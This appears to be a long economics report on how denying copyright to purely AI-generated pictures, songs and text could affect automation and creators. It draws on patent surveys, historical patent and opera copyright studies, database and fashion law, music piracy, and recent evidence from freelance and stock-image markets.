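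Firms also want patents for reasons that have little to do with stopping copies of a product. Of the managers who gave reasons for patenting a product, 82 percent mentioned blocking competitors from patenting related inventions, 59 percent preventing lawsuits and 47 percent strengthening their position in negotiations. A firm can't use copyright in purely AI-generated pictures for any of these purposes, so it may lose more than the sales that go to copiers. But this probably matters less for pictures than for electronics, where one product may need hundreds of patented parts and firms trade permission to use each other's.

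### Drugs, chemicals and publishing

Drugs are the clearest exception. The Yale managers gave product patents an average rating of 6.5 in drugs and 6.1 in organic chemicals, compared with 3.4 in computers. Among the 18 industries with ten or more respondents, drugs was the only one in which most managers rated product patents above every other method.

Levin and colleagues think this is because a molecule is easy to define. A court can establish whether two pills contain the same compound, but it is much harder to establish whether two complicated machines do the same job in substantially the same way. The managers' estimates fit this explanation. They estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitating a new drug by about 40% of the inventor's research and development spending, compared with only 7 to 15% for a major new electronic product.

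Even drug companies in the Carnegie Mellon survey used patents alongside other methods, rating patents effective for 50 percent of their new products, secrecy for 54 percent and lead time for 50 percent. Cohen and colleagues found that patents did not rank first in any industry among firms of all sizes. Among firms with sales of at least half a billion dollars, patents ranked first for products in seven of 33 industries, including drugs and car parts.

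The Carnegie Mellon figures also include printing and publishing, the manufacturing industry closest to the trades worried about AI pictures and text. Respondents there relied on sales and service to protect 66 percent of their new products and on manufacturing capability to protect 60 percent. Patents protected 12 percent, and other legal means, which could include copyright, protected 22 percent. This seems to fit Teece's argument, but the evidence is weak because only 12 laboratories answered, and a research laboratory in this industry is more likely to develop a printing method or a type of paper than to write books.

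Some industries have no good protection of any kind. In 11 of the 130 Yale industries, managers rated no method of protecting products above 5. These included milk, meat products, and nuts and bolts, which are industries that bring out few new products. The surveys can't show whether weak protection causes the lack of new products or whether there is little left to invent in these industries.

### What American firms think of copyright

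Neither survey asked about copyright separately, but an annual U.S. Census Bureau survey of more than 40,000 businesses did. In *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025) analysed the survey's answers for 2008 to 2015, weighting them to represent all American businesses outside farming with at least five employees.

About 14 percent of firms called trade secrets somewhat or very important to them, and about the same share said so of trademarks. The share was 11 percent for copyright and 5 percent for patents. Most firms evidently manage without any of these protections, partly because most, such as restaurants and building contractors, do no research and create little that anyone would copy. The 1.4 percent of firms that obtain patents carry out 87 percent of private research and development.

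The answers depend heavily on industry and size:

| Type of firm | Patents important | Trade secrets important |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 53% | 63% |
| Information technology | 15% | 38% |
| Other manufacturing | 13% | 31% |
| Retail | 5% | 15% |
| Sales above $1 billion | 34% | 40% |
| Sales below $10 million | 3% | 13% |

Firms that care about one kind of protection tend to care about all of them. Mezzanotti and Simcoe conclude that firms can't easily replace one kind with another. If they are right, a firm that loses copyright in AI output may not be able to make up for the loss with secrecy.

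Firms' behavior provides some evidence against this. Many American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that made secrets easier to defend in court. According to *Secrecy and Patents*, companies obtained 38.6 percent fewer patents a year after their state adopted it, with smaller effects later. This suggests that many of them switched from patents to secrecy when the law protected secrets better. Both findings can be true, because a firm with valuable technology will want more of every kind of protection than a restaurant does, but may still choose between secrecy and a patent for a particular invention.

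That choice exists only if the invention can be kept secret. A company can sell a product while keeping its manufacturing method secret, but anyone who buys a poster can see its design.

### How far to trust the ratings

Zvi Griliches, an economist who commented on the Yale survey when it was published, doubted that a rating of 5 meant the same thing to different managers. Managers in the same industry often disagreed widely. When he reanalysed the data, he found clear differences between industries in how well patents worked, but the differences for secrecy, cutting costs through experience, and sales and service were small enough to be mostly noise. The survey is therefore useful for identifying industries where patents matter, but much less useful for identifying those that have a good substitute for them.

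He also thought some of the questions were really about success. Any manager would like a long head start, and one who got it will call it effective, but other firms can't learn from that answer how to get one.

Griliches and Iain Cockburn compared the ratings with the stock-market values of 722 American manufacturers. Investors valued patents and research more highly in industries where managers considered patents effective. The ratings of the other methods explained almost none of the differences in market value. Mezzanotti and Simcoe made a similar check on the Census data and found that firms that call patents important obtain more of them. So managers' opinions of patents seem informative, while their opinions of secrecy and lead time are harder to verify.

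Opinions can also change for unclear reasons. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that appear in both the Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of these industries in the Yale survey, but in 24 of them eleven years later, although courts had become friendlier to patent owners in the meantime. Japanese managers who answered the Carnegie Mellon questions at about the same time ranked secrecy last among the main methods and patents near the top.

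Another problem is that the Carnegie Mellon question counts all innovations equally, whatever their value. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a firm that protects only 10 percent of its innovations with patents, but those account for 90 percent of the value. The managers of a toy company with fifty characters and one hit could truthfully say that copyright hardly matters for most of their characters.

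In 1986, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked firms how the absence of patents would have affected their efforts to innovate. In most industries, the majority said it would have had little or no effect. The drug industry was the exception. These answers were guesses about a situation the firms had never faced.

### A head start against instant copying

Manufacturers rate lead time highly because copying a manufactured product takes time and money. Levin and colleagues asked how long competitors needed to duplicate a typical unpatented new product well enough to affect the market. The typical answer was six months to a year in about half the industries and longer in most of the rest. The most common estimate of the cost of copying was 26 to 50 percent of what the innovator had spent on research and development. Managers usually thought that only six to ten firms were capable of duplicating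 a typical innovation.

None of this holds for a digital picture, which anyone with the file can copy perfectly in a second at no cost. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how losing legal protection affects sellers of pictures, music or text, and they probably understate the loss.

A simple formula shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a work's sales fade at a steady rate, and let τ be the average time it takes for a dollar of its revenue to come in. Copiers arrive after time T. Until then the seller keeps everything, and afterwards keeps a share s because of its shops, brand or audience. The capture share is then

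φ = 1 − (1 − s)e<sup>−T/τ</sup>

The term e<sup>−T/τ</sup> is the fraction of revenue still to come when the copiers arrive, and 1 − s is the share of that revenue they take. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical cases.

| Product | Average time to earn revenue (τ) | Copiers arrive after (T) | Share kept afterwards (s) | Capture share (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen gadget | 12 months | 9 months | 0.3 | 0.67 |
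| Generated poster, sold online | 12 months | 1 week | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| The same poster, sold in the maker's own shops | 12 months | 1 week | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Generated picture for a news story | 3 days | 1 week | 0.3 | 0.93 |

The gadget maker keeps two-thirds of its revenue without any legal protection, mostly because copiers take time to arrive. A week's head start barely helps the online poster seller, because the poster would have sold for a year. The same week is long enough for the news picture, because hardly anyone wants it by the time the copiers arrive.

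The puzzle-book publisher needed a capture share of 0.22 to automate, so it would automate at the online poster seller's share of 0.31. The toy company needed about 0.9, so it would keep its designers even at 0.80.

### Inventors in countries without patents

Some European countries had no patent system for part of the nineteenth century, so their history offers evidence of what inventors do without patents, which surveys of American managers can't provide. Switzerland had no lasting system until 1888, and the Netherlands abolished its own in 1869.

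Patent counts can't measure invention in countries without patent laws, so the economic historian Petra Moser counted exhibits at world's fairs instead. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser 2005) uses close to 15,000 innovations shown at the Crystal Palace in London in 1851 and the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876. The fairs' catalogues listed innovations whether or not anyone had patented them. Moser compared how each country's exhibits were spread across industries.

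Moser expected inventors without patents to avoid machines, which a competitor could take apart, and to favour things they could keep secret. In her working paper (Moser 2003), she reports that inventors in countries without patent laws did concentrate in industries where secrecy worked relatively well, such as food processing and scientific instruments. At the Crystal Palace, scientific instruments made up about a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patent laws, but no more than a seventh of those from other countries. After the Netherlands abolished patents, food processing rose from 11 to 37 percent of Dutch exhibits.

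Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the total amount of innovation. If the same held for AI output, withholding exclusive rights would redirect automation more than slow it.

This period is useful partly because its patent laws were not simply a response to the inventions. If machine builders lobby for patents, a country may have patents because it has machine builders. NBER's *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation* explains that Moser chose national differences that arose before interest groups began lobbying to change patent policy.

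Her comparison has several weaknesses. Only a few countries lacked patents, and they were small. Swiss craftsmen had made watches and precision instruments for generations, and would probably have exhibited plenty of them with or without patents. The Dutch change is more persuasive because it lets us compare one country before and after, but food industries can grow for many reasons over 25 years.

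The exhibits may also be a biased sample of inventions. A Swiss engineer with an unprotected new machine had good reason not to show it in a hall full of competitors. If such engineers stayed at home, countries without patents would appear to produce fewer machines than they did, and the shift towards industries that relied on secrecy would look larger than it was. But inventors who relied on secrecy may also have stayed away, which would make the shift look smaller.

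Her finding on the total amount of innovation is less certain than her finding on its direction. Donges and Selgert (2021) used exhibits in the same way to study German states, which had their own patent laws before 1877. They found significantly more exhibits after states adopted the Prussian patent law, so a change in patent law can alter the total. But they attribute the rise to stronger competition and the freer spread of knowledge, so their result doesn't show that inventors need stronger exclusive rights.

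### What chemistry adds

If the ease of copying determines how much inventors need patents, they should patent more when copying becomes easier, even if the law stays the same. Nineteenth-century chemistry offers a test. A dye maker could once sell a product for years without competitors working out what was in it. Then chemical analysis improved, and the periodic table, first published in 1869, made unknown substances easier to identify.

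Moser (2012) examined more than 8,000 British and American innovations from world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. Inventors were most likely to patent in industries where competitors could easily reverse-engineer products. As secrecy became less effective in the chemical industry, inventors there turned to patents. This shift supports her explanation of the earlier results better than a comparison of countries can, because watchmaking traditions and national wealth can't explain a change within one industry.

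In the same data, British inventors had not patented 89 percent of their 1851 exhibits, which is evidence against the view that patents shaped most invention. British and American inventors also made similar decisions about patenting, although their laws differed. Having no patent law apparently had a large effect, yet differences between patent laws had little. This may be because a minority of inventors, such as machine builders, depended heavily on patents and would have changed fields without them, while everyone else hardly noticed the details of the law.

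Moser (2010), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, found that American chemical innovation became less geographically concentrated after patenting rose. Published patents let people in other towns learn about inventions that would otherwise tend to stay with the workers who knew them. Firms that respond to a loss of legal protection with more secrecy may therefore slow other people's work as well as protect their own. The effect would be smaller for pictures and songs, which reveal most of what a competitor needs.

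### Italian opera and the case for copyright

The best evidence that exclusive rights increase creative work comes from opera. In *Copyrights and Creativity* (2020), Michela Giorcelli and Petra Moser studied 2,598 operas that premiered in eight Italian states between 1770 and 1900. Their study is closer to the dispute about AI output than any study of patents, because it concerns copyright and because scores were easy to copy once they left the composer's hands.

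The comparison depends on the timing of Napoleon's victories. Lombardy and Venetia came under French influence early enough to adopt France's copyright law. Other Italian states came under French rule later and received the French civil code of 1804, which did not include copyright. Because all these states experienced war and French government but only some gained copyright, it is harder to attribute the whole difference to Napoleon's other reforms.

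After Lombardy and Venetia adopted copyright, they produced more new operas per year than the comparison states. Their operas were also better by two measures: more of them were popular at the time, and more of them lasted. Yang and Zhang cite this finding as evidence that copyright encourages creativity by increasing payments to authors. Without copyright, a composer earned most of his money from the theatre that commissioned the opera. With it, he could also charge other theatres for later performances, which gave him a reason to write operas audiences would want to hear again.

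Basic copyright protection seems to have mattered, but Giorcelli and Moser found much weaker evidence that making it last longer had any further effect. This is relevant because the human authorship requirement removes all copyright from purely AI-generated output, not just the last decades.

The study leaves some doubt about how much copyright increased the total number of operas, because composers could move between states. Milan and Venice had two of the most famous opera houses in Europe. If copyright attracted composers who would otherwise have worked in Naples or Rome, some of the operas Lombardy gained would have been written anyway, in other states. Moving would not so easily explain why the operas lasted longer, though.

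The opera study and Moser's study of the world's fairs don't really contradict each other. Operas took months of skilled work, were easy to copy and could earn money for decades, so their composers had a great deal to gain from copyright, while a cheese maker with a secret recipe had little to gain from a patent. The opera study does undermine the broader claim that creators can always find another way to get paid and so will produce just as much without exclusive rights.

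### What this predicts for AI output

The evidence suggests that the effects of withholding copyright from AI output will vary widely between products, depending largely on how easily competitors can copy them once they are sold. Surface designs, posters, stock pictures and recorded songs are the most exposed, because the buyer receives everything needed to make copies. Internal material, such as staff manuals, and short-lived products, such as weekend-sale leaflets, are much less exposed. So are products whose sellers own the shops or control access to the audience.

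If firms behave like the inventors in the countries Moser studied, they will use AI more for work they can hide or sell quickly and less for work that competitors can copy for years. Her results and the surveys support this shift more strongly than a general slowdown. A slowdown is most likely in work that, like opera, is expensive to make even with AI, easy to copy and valuable for a long time. Drugs are similar, though the question there concerns patents and whether AI systems can be named as inventors.

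This is all inferred from human invention, and AI output could behave differently. A Swiss inventor without patents could change fields but couldn't get protection by making the same machine in another way, whereas a toy company can protect a character by paying a person to draw it instead of using AI. Firms may therefore keep more human work than Moser's results suggest.

Because AI songs are cheap to make, however, the Italian evidence probably overstates how far a lack of copyright would reduce their supply. An opera composer who expected others to copy his work might decide not to spend six months on it, whereas somebody will probably release a generated song anyway. The evidence is a better guide to expensive projects, such as filming a generated script.

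## How did databases, fashion and other trades fare with little protection?

Some trades have long sold things that competitors may legally copy. Databases are the closest parallel to purely AI-generated output, because they can cost millions of dollars to compile, take minutes to copy and often contain nothing that a human author created. Since 1991, American copyright law has not protected the mere effort of compiling a database. Five years later the European Union created a special right to reward that effort, so the American and European database industries can be compared.

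### A copied phone book

The American ruling came from a dispute over telephone listings. Rural Telephone Service, a phone company in northwest Kansas, published a free directory of about 7,700 subscribers and earned money from yellow pages advertisements. Feist Publications wanted the same names for a larger directory covering 11 telephone areas. Rural was the only company that refused to license its listings, so Feist took them without permission. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's book, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones Rural had planted to catch copiers.

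Some lower courts had treated copyright as a reward for the hard work of gathering facts, a theory known as "sweat of the brow". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). It held that copyright requires at least a little creativity, and that a person who finds a fact has not created it. A compiler can own a creative selection or arrangement of facts, but a list of names in alphabetical order doesn't qualify. The Court also held that the Constitution requires originality, so Congress could not simply restore copyright in bare facts. The Copyright Office reasons similarly that Jason Allen's 624 attempts with Midjourney don't make up for a lack of authorship.

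Rural, a telephone company, still had reasons to publish its directory after losing Feist v. Rural. Kansas required it to issue one, it already had the names because it connected the phones, and advertisers paid for the book. A firm that has to gather its information from scratch has much more to lose when others copy it.

### Europe's database right

The EU's 1996 directive gives a right to anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database, even if the work involves no creativity. For 15 years, the owner can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents, and a substantial new investment in them renews the term. European lawmakers hoped the right would help their database industry catch up with the American one. Several bills for a similar right failed in the US Congress.

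The best available count comes from the commercial *Gale Directory of Databases*. It listed 3,092 databases from the EU in 1998 and 4,085 in 2001, but only 3,095 in 2004, according to the European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005). The Commission called the database right's economic impact "unproven", but expected strong resistance to repeal because European publishers insisted that the right was crucial to their business.

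A second review, the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), reached much the same conclusion, with a warning that the evidence was limited. Between 2002 and 2004, Europe's share of the directory's entries fell from 33 to 24 percent, while the share of the United States, which lacks Europe's special right for databases, rose from 62 to 72 percent. The ratio then stayed fairly stable at about three to one. In 2013 the directory listed 14,604 American databases and 4,684 European ones.

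About half of those who responded to the Commission's public consultation thought that the right encouraged investment in data processing or stimulated the production of databases. But in a separate survey, most database owners said that it had not influenced their own decisions to collect data or set up a database. Owners tended to value it instead because it helped them against strangers who copied their data from the web.

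A 2004 decision by the EU's highest court provides a small test. The court held that the database right rewards investment in collecting existing data but not in creating data, so a football league has no such right in the fixture list it draws up. According to the European Commission's evaluation, leagues kept producing fixture lists anyway because they need them to run their matches. In this respect, a fixture list resembles a staff manual or a sale leaflet.

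COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain, wants the European database right abolished. Its *Database Directive Study* (2018) quotes the research behind the Commission's second evaluation. That research found evidence that the United States did not need such a right, but warned that abolishing the European one could cost more than keeping it. A country that granted ownership of AI output as an experiment might have similar trouble ending it.

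### How ProCD sold facts that anyone could copy

American database companies relied on other ways of making customers pay. A subscription service can keep its data behind a password and show users only the records they look up. It can also charge more for current data than old data. A seller who hands over a complete copy can attach a licence that limits what the buyer may do with it.

A software company called ProCD used a licence. It had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories, which it sold on compact discs. Households paid about $150 for the set, while businesses, which used the listings to find customers, paid more. The household licence allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the household version in a shop in Wisconsin in 1994 and resold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. The Seventh Circuit,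 in *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), assumed that ProCD had no copyright in the data but enforced the licence. (The Seventh Circuit is the federal appeals court in Chicago.)

The licence was valuable because it let ProCD charge two prices. Suppose a database cost $10 million, and 40,000 households would pay $150 for it while 2,000 businesses would pay $3,000. Each group would bring in $6 million, for a total of $12 million. If businesses could use the household version, everyone would pay $150 and revenue would fall to $6.3 million. If ProCD sold only to businesses at $3,000, it would earn $6 million. In this example, ProCD can recover its costs only by charging both prices. Without an enforceable licence, φ would be about 0.53 ($6.3 million out of $12 million), but ProCD would need 0.83 to break even.

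Like any contract, the licence bound only ProCD's own customers, so it probably could not have stopped someone who copied the listings from Zeidenberg's website. But ProCD also owned the copyright in the search program it sold with the data, so a rival who copied the whole disc would infringe. Telephone listings also go out of date, so Zeidenberg had to buy two updated versions, under the same licence, to keep his service current.

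Some AI output resembles ProCD's listings. A company that uses AI to write daily summaries of new building permits could sell them by subscription, because last month's summary is worth little to a copier. The database evidence is therefore more encouraging for sellers of AI-generated information than for sellers of posters, which keep their value longer.

In Europe, a lack of legal rights can also lead to tighter contracts. The EU directive guarantees that lawful users of a protected database can reuse small parts of it, and contracts can't override this guarantee. In 2015, in a case involving the airline Ryanair, the EU's highest court held that the guarantee doesn't apply to databases with neither copyright nor the special right. The owner of an unprotected database may therefore impose stricter terms on its customers than the owner of a protected one.

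### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

The United States already led Europe in databases before the European database right existed. In 1992 the United States produced 56 percent of commercial titles on CD-ROM, then an important way of selling data, and Europe produced 15 percent. American firms may have stayed ahead because of their large home market or their early start.

Legal protection may have helped Britain's early database industry. *A drafting history and general overview of the Database Directive* cites an official estimate that Britain held half of Europe's market for online databases in 1992. At that time, British copyright covered compilations that took effort but little creativity, whereas most continental countries demanded more originality. But British firms could also sell in English to customers around the world, so the law may not be the reason for their success.

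The directive also increased protection in only some places. It raised the standard for copyright in databases to the stricter continental one, then added the new right for databases that failed to meet it. British publishers exchanged one form of protection for another, while many continental publishers gained protection they had never had. A total for the whole EU combines the two groups.

The database count is crude, because a short list of suppliers and a huge archive of court decisions can each be one entry. Databases were also moving from discs to the internet, which made them cheaper to produce and could have changed their number by more than any legal reform did.

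European firms also used contracts and access controls. In the Commission's consultation, 52.5 percent of owners said they always used contract terms to control copying. In the separate survey, 24 respondents relied moderately or heavily on technical measures such as passwords, 18 on contracts and 17 on database rights. The database right added to protection that already worked fairly well. Its weak effect doesn't show that sellers of easily copied pictures, who lack those other protections, would do equally well without copyright.

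There is a further difference that matters for jobs. American law refuses copyright in bare facts whether a clerk or a machine collected them, so a database publisher gives up no rights when it replaces its clerks with an AI system. The capture share is the same for both versions, and automation pays when

φR − C<sub>A</sub> > φR − C<sub>H</sub>

The revenue is the same either way, so the publisher automates whenever the AI system is cheaper and equally good. The human authorship requirement can slow automation only where human work would have had protection that AI work lacks. Database companies can therefore show how sellers cope without exclusive rights, but not whether firms would keep employing people to get those rights.

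### Fashion and the speed of copying

American fashion designers have the same problem. Copyright in the United States can cover a picture printed on a dress, but it has never covered the design of the dress itself. Clothing makers still bring out thousands of new designs every season. *The Piracy Paradox Revisited* (Raustiala and Sprigman, 2009) puts annual American clothing sales at nearly $200 billion.

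The two law professors had proposed an explanation three years earlier in *The Piracy Paradox* (Raustiala and Sprigman 2006). They argued that copying helps the industry as a whole by making clothes go out of fashion sooner. A new style appeals to people who want to stand out. Once copies are common, those people lose interest and buy something newer. Copying also helps establish which styles are in fashion that season, so shoppers know what to buy.

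Fashion copying was already fast in 1916, when an observer quoted in *Faster Fashion* (Raustiala and Sprigman, 2021) complained that copies of an expensive design appeared within 48 hours. His only answer was to bring out so many designs, so often, that the copiers fell behind.

AI makes it cheaper to profit from selling a design before others copy it. Suppose a design earns $1,000 a day for the two days before copies arrive and nothing afterwards. If a designer charges $3,000 for it, the clothing company loses $1,000. If a generator produces an equally good design for $50, the company makes $1,950. When nobody has exclusive rights, fast copying can encourage automation, because only cheap designs earn back their cost in time.

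Hemphill and Suk (2009), the main critics of the piracy paradox, distinguish between following a trend and copying a particular design. In *The Law, Culture, and Economics of Fashion*, they accept that designers need to borrow from one another, since shoppers want to join a trend while still looking different. They object to chains that sell close copies of individual designs, such as Forever 21's version of a dress by the small label Foley & Corinna. They propose a narrow right against such copies, which take sales from the designer without adding variety.

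Hemphill and Suk also argue that copying distorts which kinds of design firms invest in. Trademark law protects a brand's name and logo, but copyright doesn't protect the cut of a bag. A famous company can cover its bags with its logo, while a little-known designer whose work depends on shape has no such protection. This redirection affects what people design, not whether people or machines design it. Congress considered at least seven bills to protect fashion designs between 2006 and 2012 and passed none of them.

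The size of the American market shows that fashion can survive copying, but it doesn't show that copying helps. A country can prosper with weak protection partly because other countries pay for the original work, and American manufacturers spent decades copying foreign designers. Suk explains in Harvard Magazine's *Jeannie Suk advocates copyright protection for fashion designers' work* that they traditionally went to Paris and Milan to find new styles, and that people have only recently come to think of Americans as leading designers.

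Trademarks work well for AI output. A sportswear company can put its logo on a shirt that AI designed, and competitors still can't use the logo, though an unknown seller gains little from this protection.

The effect of copying on taste carries over much less well to AI output. An advertiser may want a new picture after three competitors have used the old one, but a diagram in a repair manual is just as useful after a thousand people have copied it. Clothes also take time and material to copy, unlike an image file.

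### Chefs who police one another

Haute cuisine relies more on reputation. A restaurant can't copyright a dish, and American copyright doesn't cover a bare list of ingredients. *Knockoffs can spark innovation, boost economy, law professor argues* (2013) reports that Sprigman counts cuisine, stand-up comedy and font design among the trades that thrive without legal protection.

Emmanuelle Fauchart and Eric von Hippel studied leading French chefs in 2008 and found that they followed three unwritten rules. A chef should not copy another chef's recipe exactly, should not pass on a secret that a colleague has shared, and should credit whoever developed an important technique or dish. A chef who breaks these rules risks a bad reputation, and colleagues may refuse to share information with him, which matters because chefs learn a lot from one another.

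These findings describe a small elite. Chefs may also respond to a copier differently from how they say they would. The rules don't stop a supermarket from selling a frozen version of the dish. Restaurants also have complementary assets, such as skilled cooks and a dining room that people want to visit.

American dressmakers tried to enforce a similar rule on a much larger scale. They could not rely on everybody knowing everybody else, so they needed an organised boycott. In 1932 a group of them formed the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Raustiala and Sprigman describe the guild as a cartel. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the boycott broke antitrust law, and copying spread again.

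Sellers of AI output mostly lack the conditions that make the chefs' rules work. A generated picture can come from any of millions of people, many of them anonymous, and a copier may never need a favour from the person who made it. Informal rules against copying might survive in a small trade, such as board-game publishing, where the same people meet at fairs every year. But publishers who know each other that well may also disapprove of replacing illustrators with AI, and might discourage each other from using AI pictures at all.

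### Recorded music after file sharing

Unlike the other trades, music kept its copyright, but that copyright became hard to enforce. From 1999, file-sharing services such as Napster let people copy songs from one another for free. According to the economists' volume edited by Lutes, revenue from recorded music fell by half, but the production of new music did not fall. The chapter by Reimers and Waldfogel, which draws on Waldfogel's earlier research, attributes this to the lower cost of recording, distributing and promoting music. Evidence also suggests that the new music was good by recent historical standards. Similar changes took place in books, films, television and photography.

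The usual prediction that less protection leads to less creative work assumes that costs stay the same. Suppose one album in twenty earns $2 million, the rest earn nothing, and nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. Each album earns $100,000 on average, so if it costs $80,000 to make, the record label can expect a profit of $20,000. If file sharing halves the revenue, the label can expect a loss of $30,000. But if cheaper recording and distribution also cut the cost to $20,000, the expected profit is $30,000, which is higher than before file sharing.

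To break even, the label needs a capture share of at least its cost divided by its revenue under full protection. In this example, that minimum falls from 0.8 to 0.2. AI lowers the cost of a song or picture much further, so this part of the parallel applies very well to AI output.

Cheaper production is more valuable because labels can't reliably predict which albums will succeed, so some of the extra albums turn out to be hits. If labels could spot hits in advance, they would already be making all the good albums, and lower costs would add only mediocre ones. The same should apply to AI output. A company that can afford to try a thousand characters instead of ten has a better chance of finding a popular one, even if copiers then take some of the profit.

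The music evidence is limited because piracy and cheaper technology arrived at about the same time, and the number of new recordings shows only their combined effect. Stronger enforcement might have led to still more music, or to more recordings that are expensive to make, such as orchestral ones. Reimers and Waldfogel warn against judging AI by only one of its effects.

Record labels also kept a legal right that sellers of purely AI-generated songs in the United States don't have. They could sue file-sharing services, and legitimate online music shops had to pay them for a licence. Musicians could also earn money from concerts, but a song with no performer can't bring in concert income. For both reasons, φ is likely to be lower for generated songs than it was for human music during the file-sharing years.

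For workers, the most important difference between digitization and AI generators is the source of the savings. Digitization replaced expensive studios and factories with cheap recording software, but somebody still had to write and perform the song. A generator saves money by doing the musician's work. Digitization therefore shows that the supply of songs can hold up when revenue collapses, but it is much weaker evidence on whether musicians can still make a living.

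Reimers and Waldfogel leave open what happens to people who use AI to work faster. Suppose AI lets an illustrator make twice as many pictures in a week, and she charges less for each. If customers respond by ordering three times as many pictures, the total work for illustrators rises by half. If they order only 20 percent more, it falls by 40 percent. Shops probably can't use three times as many drawings for weekend-sale leaflets, however cheap the drawings become, because they hold a limited number of sales. People who self-publish books might order that many more, since many of their books have no illustrations now.

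## What happened to AI art, books and music sold without copyright?

Since late 2022, people have put very large numbers of AI pictures, novels and songs on sale, so there is now direct evidence as well as the parallels with phone books and dresses.

### Freelance art after the Thaler ruling

The most direct test comes from freelance websites, where clients hire artists for small projects such as logos and book covers. Within days of the district court's ruling against Thaler in August 2023, Fiverr, one of the largest of these websites, announced that its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, supported the decision (Fiverr, 2023).

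*AI Art in the Gig Economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, 2025) examined the effect of the ruling. The price of AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32 percent afterwards, according to Yang and Zhang, who cite the study to show that copyright in AI output matters economically.

The theory predicts a fall, since a logo is worth less to a client if anyone may copy it. If the ruling caused the whole fall, clients valued a picture they could not own at 68 percent of one they thought they could own. That corresponds roughly to a capture share (φ) of 0.68, at which the puzzle-book publisher would automate but the toy company would not.

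The full loss of value may be larger than 32 percent. The Copyright Office had cancelled the registration of Kashtanova's Midjourney pictures six months before the ruling, so some clients probably already valued AI art less.

But prices for this kind of work were under pressure for reasons unrelated to copyright. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of Bangladeshi freelancers, quotes a student who had moved from graphic design to academic writing. His community once had an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but people now do it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid, and then AI and template websites such as Canva. Some clients pushed offers down just by saying they could do the job themselves with AI.

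Demand had also started to shift before the court ruled. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of employment research, describes a study of job posts on an online labour platform before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Demand for writing fell by 30 percent relative to work that depends more on manual skills, and demand for software and web development fell by 21 percent.

Comparing AI art with hand-drawn art on the same websites could overstate how much the ruling lowered AI art prices. The ruling didn't affect hand-drawn art directly, but if clients who give up on AI art hire illustrators instead, illustrators' prices rise, and the price gap widens by more than AI prices fell.

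### Why a lower price is not less automation

The price of AI art can fall because buyers want less of it or because sellers can supply it more cheaply. Suppose a website handles 1,000 AI art projects a month at $100 each, and the price drops to $68. If clients who need to own the copyright in their pictures have left for human illustrators, the number of AI projects might fall to 600, which would mean automation has slowed. If better generators have let freelancers finish each job in half the time, the number might rise to 1,800. The price is $68 in both cases, so we need the number of projects to tell which one happened.

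The ruling could speed up automation for some clients. A shop that needs a drawing for a weekend-sale leaflet doesn't care who copies it. Suppose an illustrator charges $90. If the ruling lowers the price of AI art from $100 to $68, the shop will switch from hiring her to buying AI art. The ruling would then redirect automation, because clients who care about ownership would move towards human artists and the others would move towards AI.

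Freelancers may have little reason to stop using AI either. Someone who spends $2 on a generator and half an hour choosing among the results still earns good money at a price of $68. A fall of a third in the price would hurt an illustrator who spends two days on the same job far more.

Early data on artists' incomes are inconclusive. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* finds little evidence that earnings fell through 2023 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though some of its estimates show weaker employment growth in those occupations that year. Generators were much less capable in 2023 than they are now, and the study compares occupations by their exposure to AI, not by how much their clients need copyright.

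Some sellers have not thought about copyright. The Canadian artist Jon Rafman paints brushstroke patterns on canvas and prints AI-generated images over them. This might satisfy the human authorship requirement, but he told The Art Newspaper (2023) that he had never considered it. His collectors buy a physical canvas by a known artist, which they would not get from a stranger's copy of the image.

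### A picture library that let AI images in

A stock image library charges businesses, bloggers and journalists to use ready-made pictures. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one with almost half a billion images and videos. The library began allowing AI images in December 2022 if sellers labelled them, but kept them out of some categories out of concern about the legal risk of AI images that contain brand names.

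This gives the study a control group. Goldberg and Lam compared categories that admitted AI images with categories that did not, measuring the change in each over the same period. Anything that affected the whole library, such as a general rise in demand for pictures, should cancel out. Their sample contained over 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and other producers (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*).

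| Monthly measure | Estimated effect of admitting AI images |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | Up 88% |
| Sellers who don't use AI | Down 23% |
| New images | Up 78%, or about 4,900 |
| New images made without AI | Down about 800 |
| Total image sales | Up 39% |

These estimates imply about 5,700 new AI images a month, which is the rise of 4,900 plus the 800 that replaced other pictures. Roughly one picture made without AI disappeared for every seven AI images that arrived. Although most of the AI output was additional, nearly a quarter of the sellers who didn't use AI left, and sales of pictures made without AI fell substantially.

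The remaining sellers faced more competition for each sale. The number of new images grew twice as fast as sales, so sales per new image fell by about 22 percent. This figure is rough because buyers also license older pictures. A seller using an AI image generator can make up for the drop by uploading more, but a photographer who needs a day for each shoot mostly can't.

Buyers benefited because the images became more varied and slightly better. Goldberg and Lam found that variety rose by 28 to 35 percent, depending on the measure, and they judged quality by using a statistical model to predict how well the images would sell. Some of the improvement was in images made without AI, probably because weaker artists had left.

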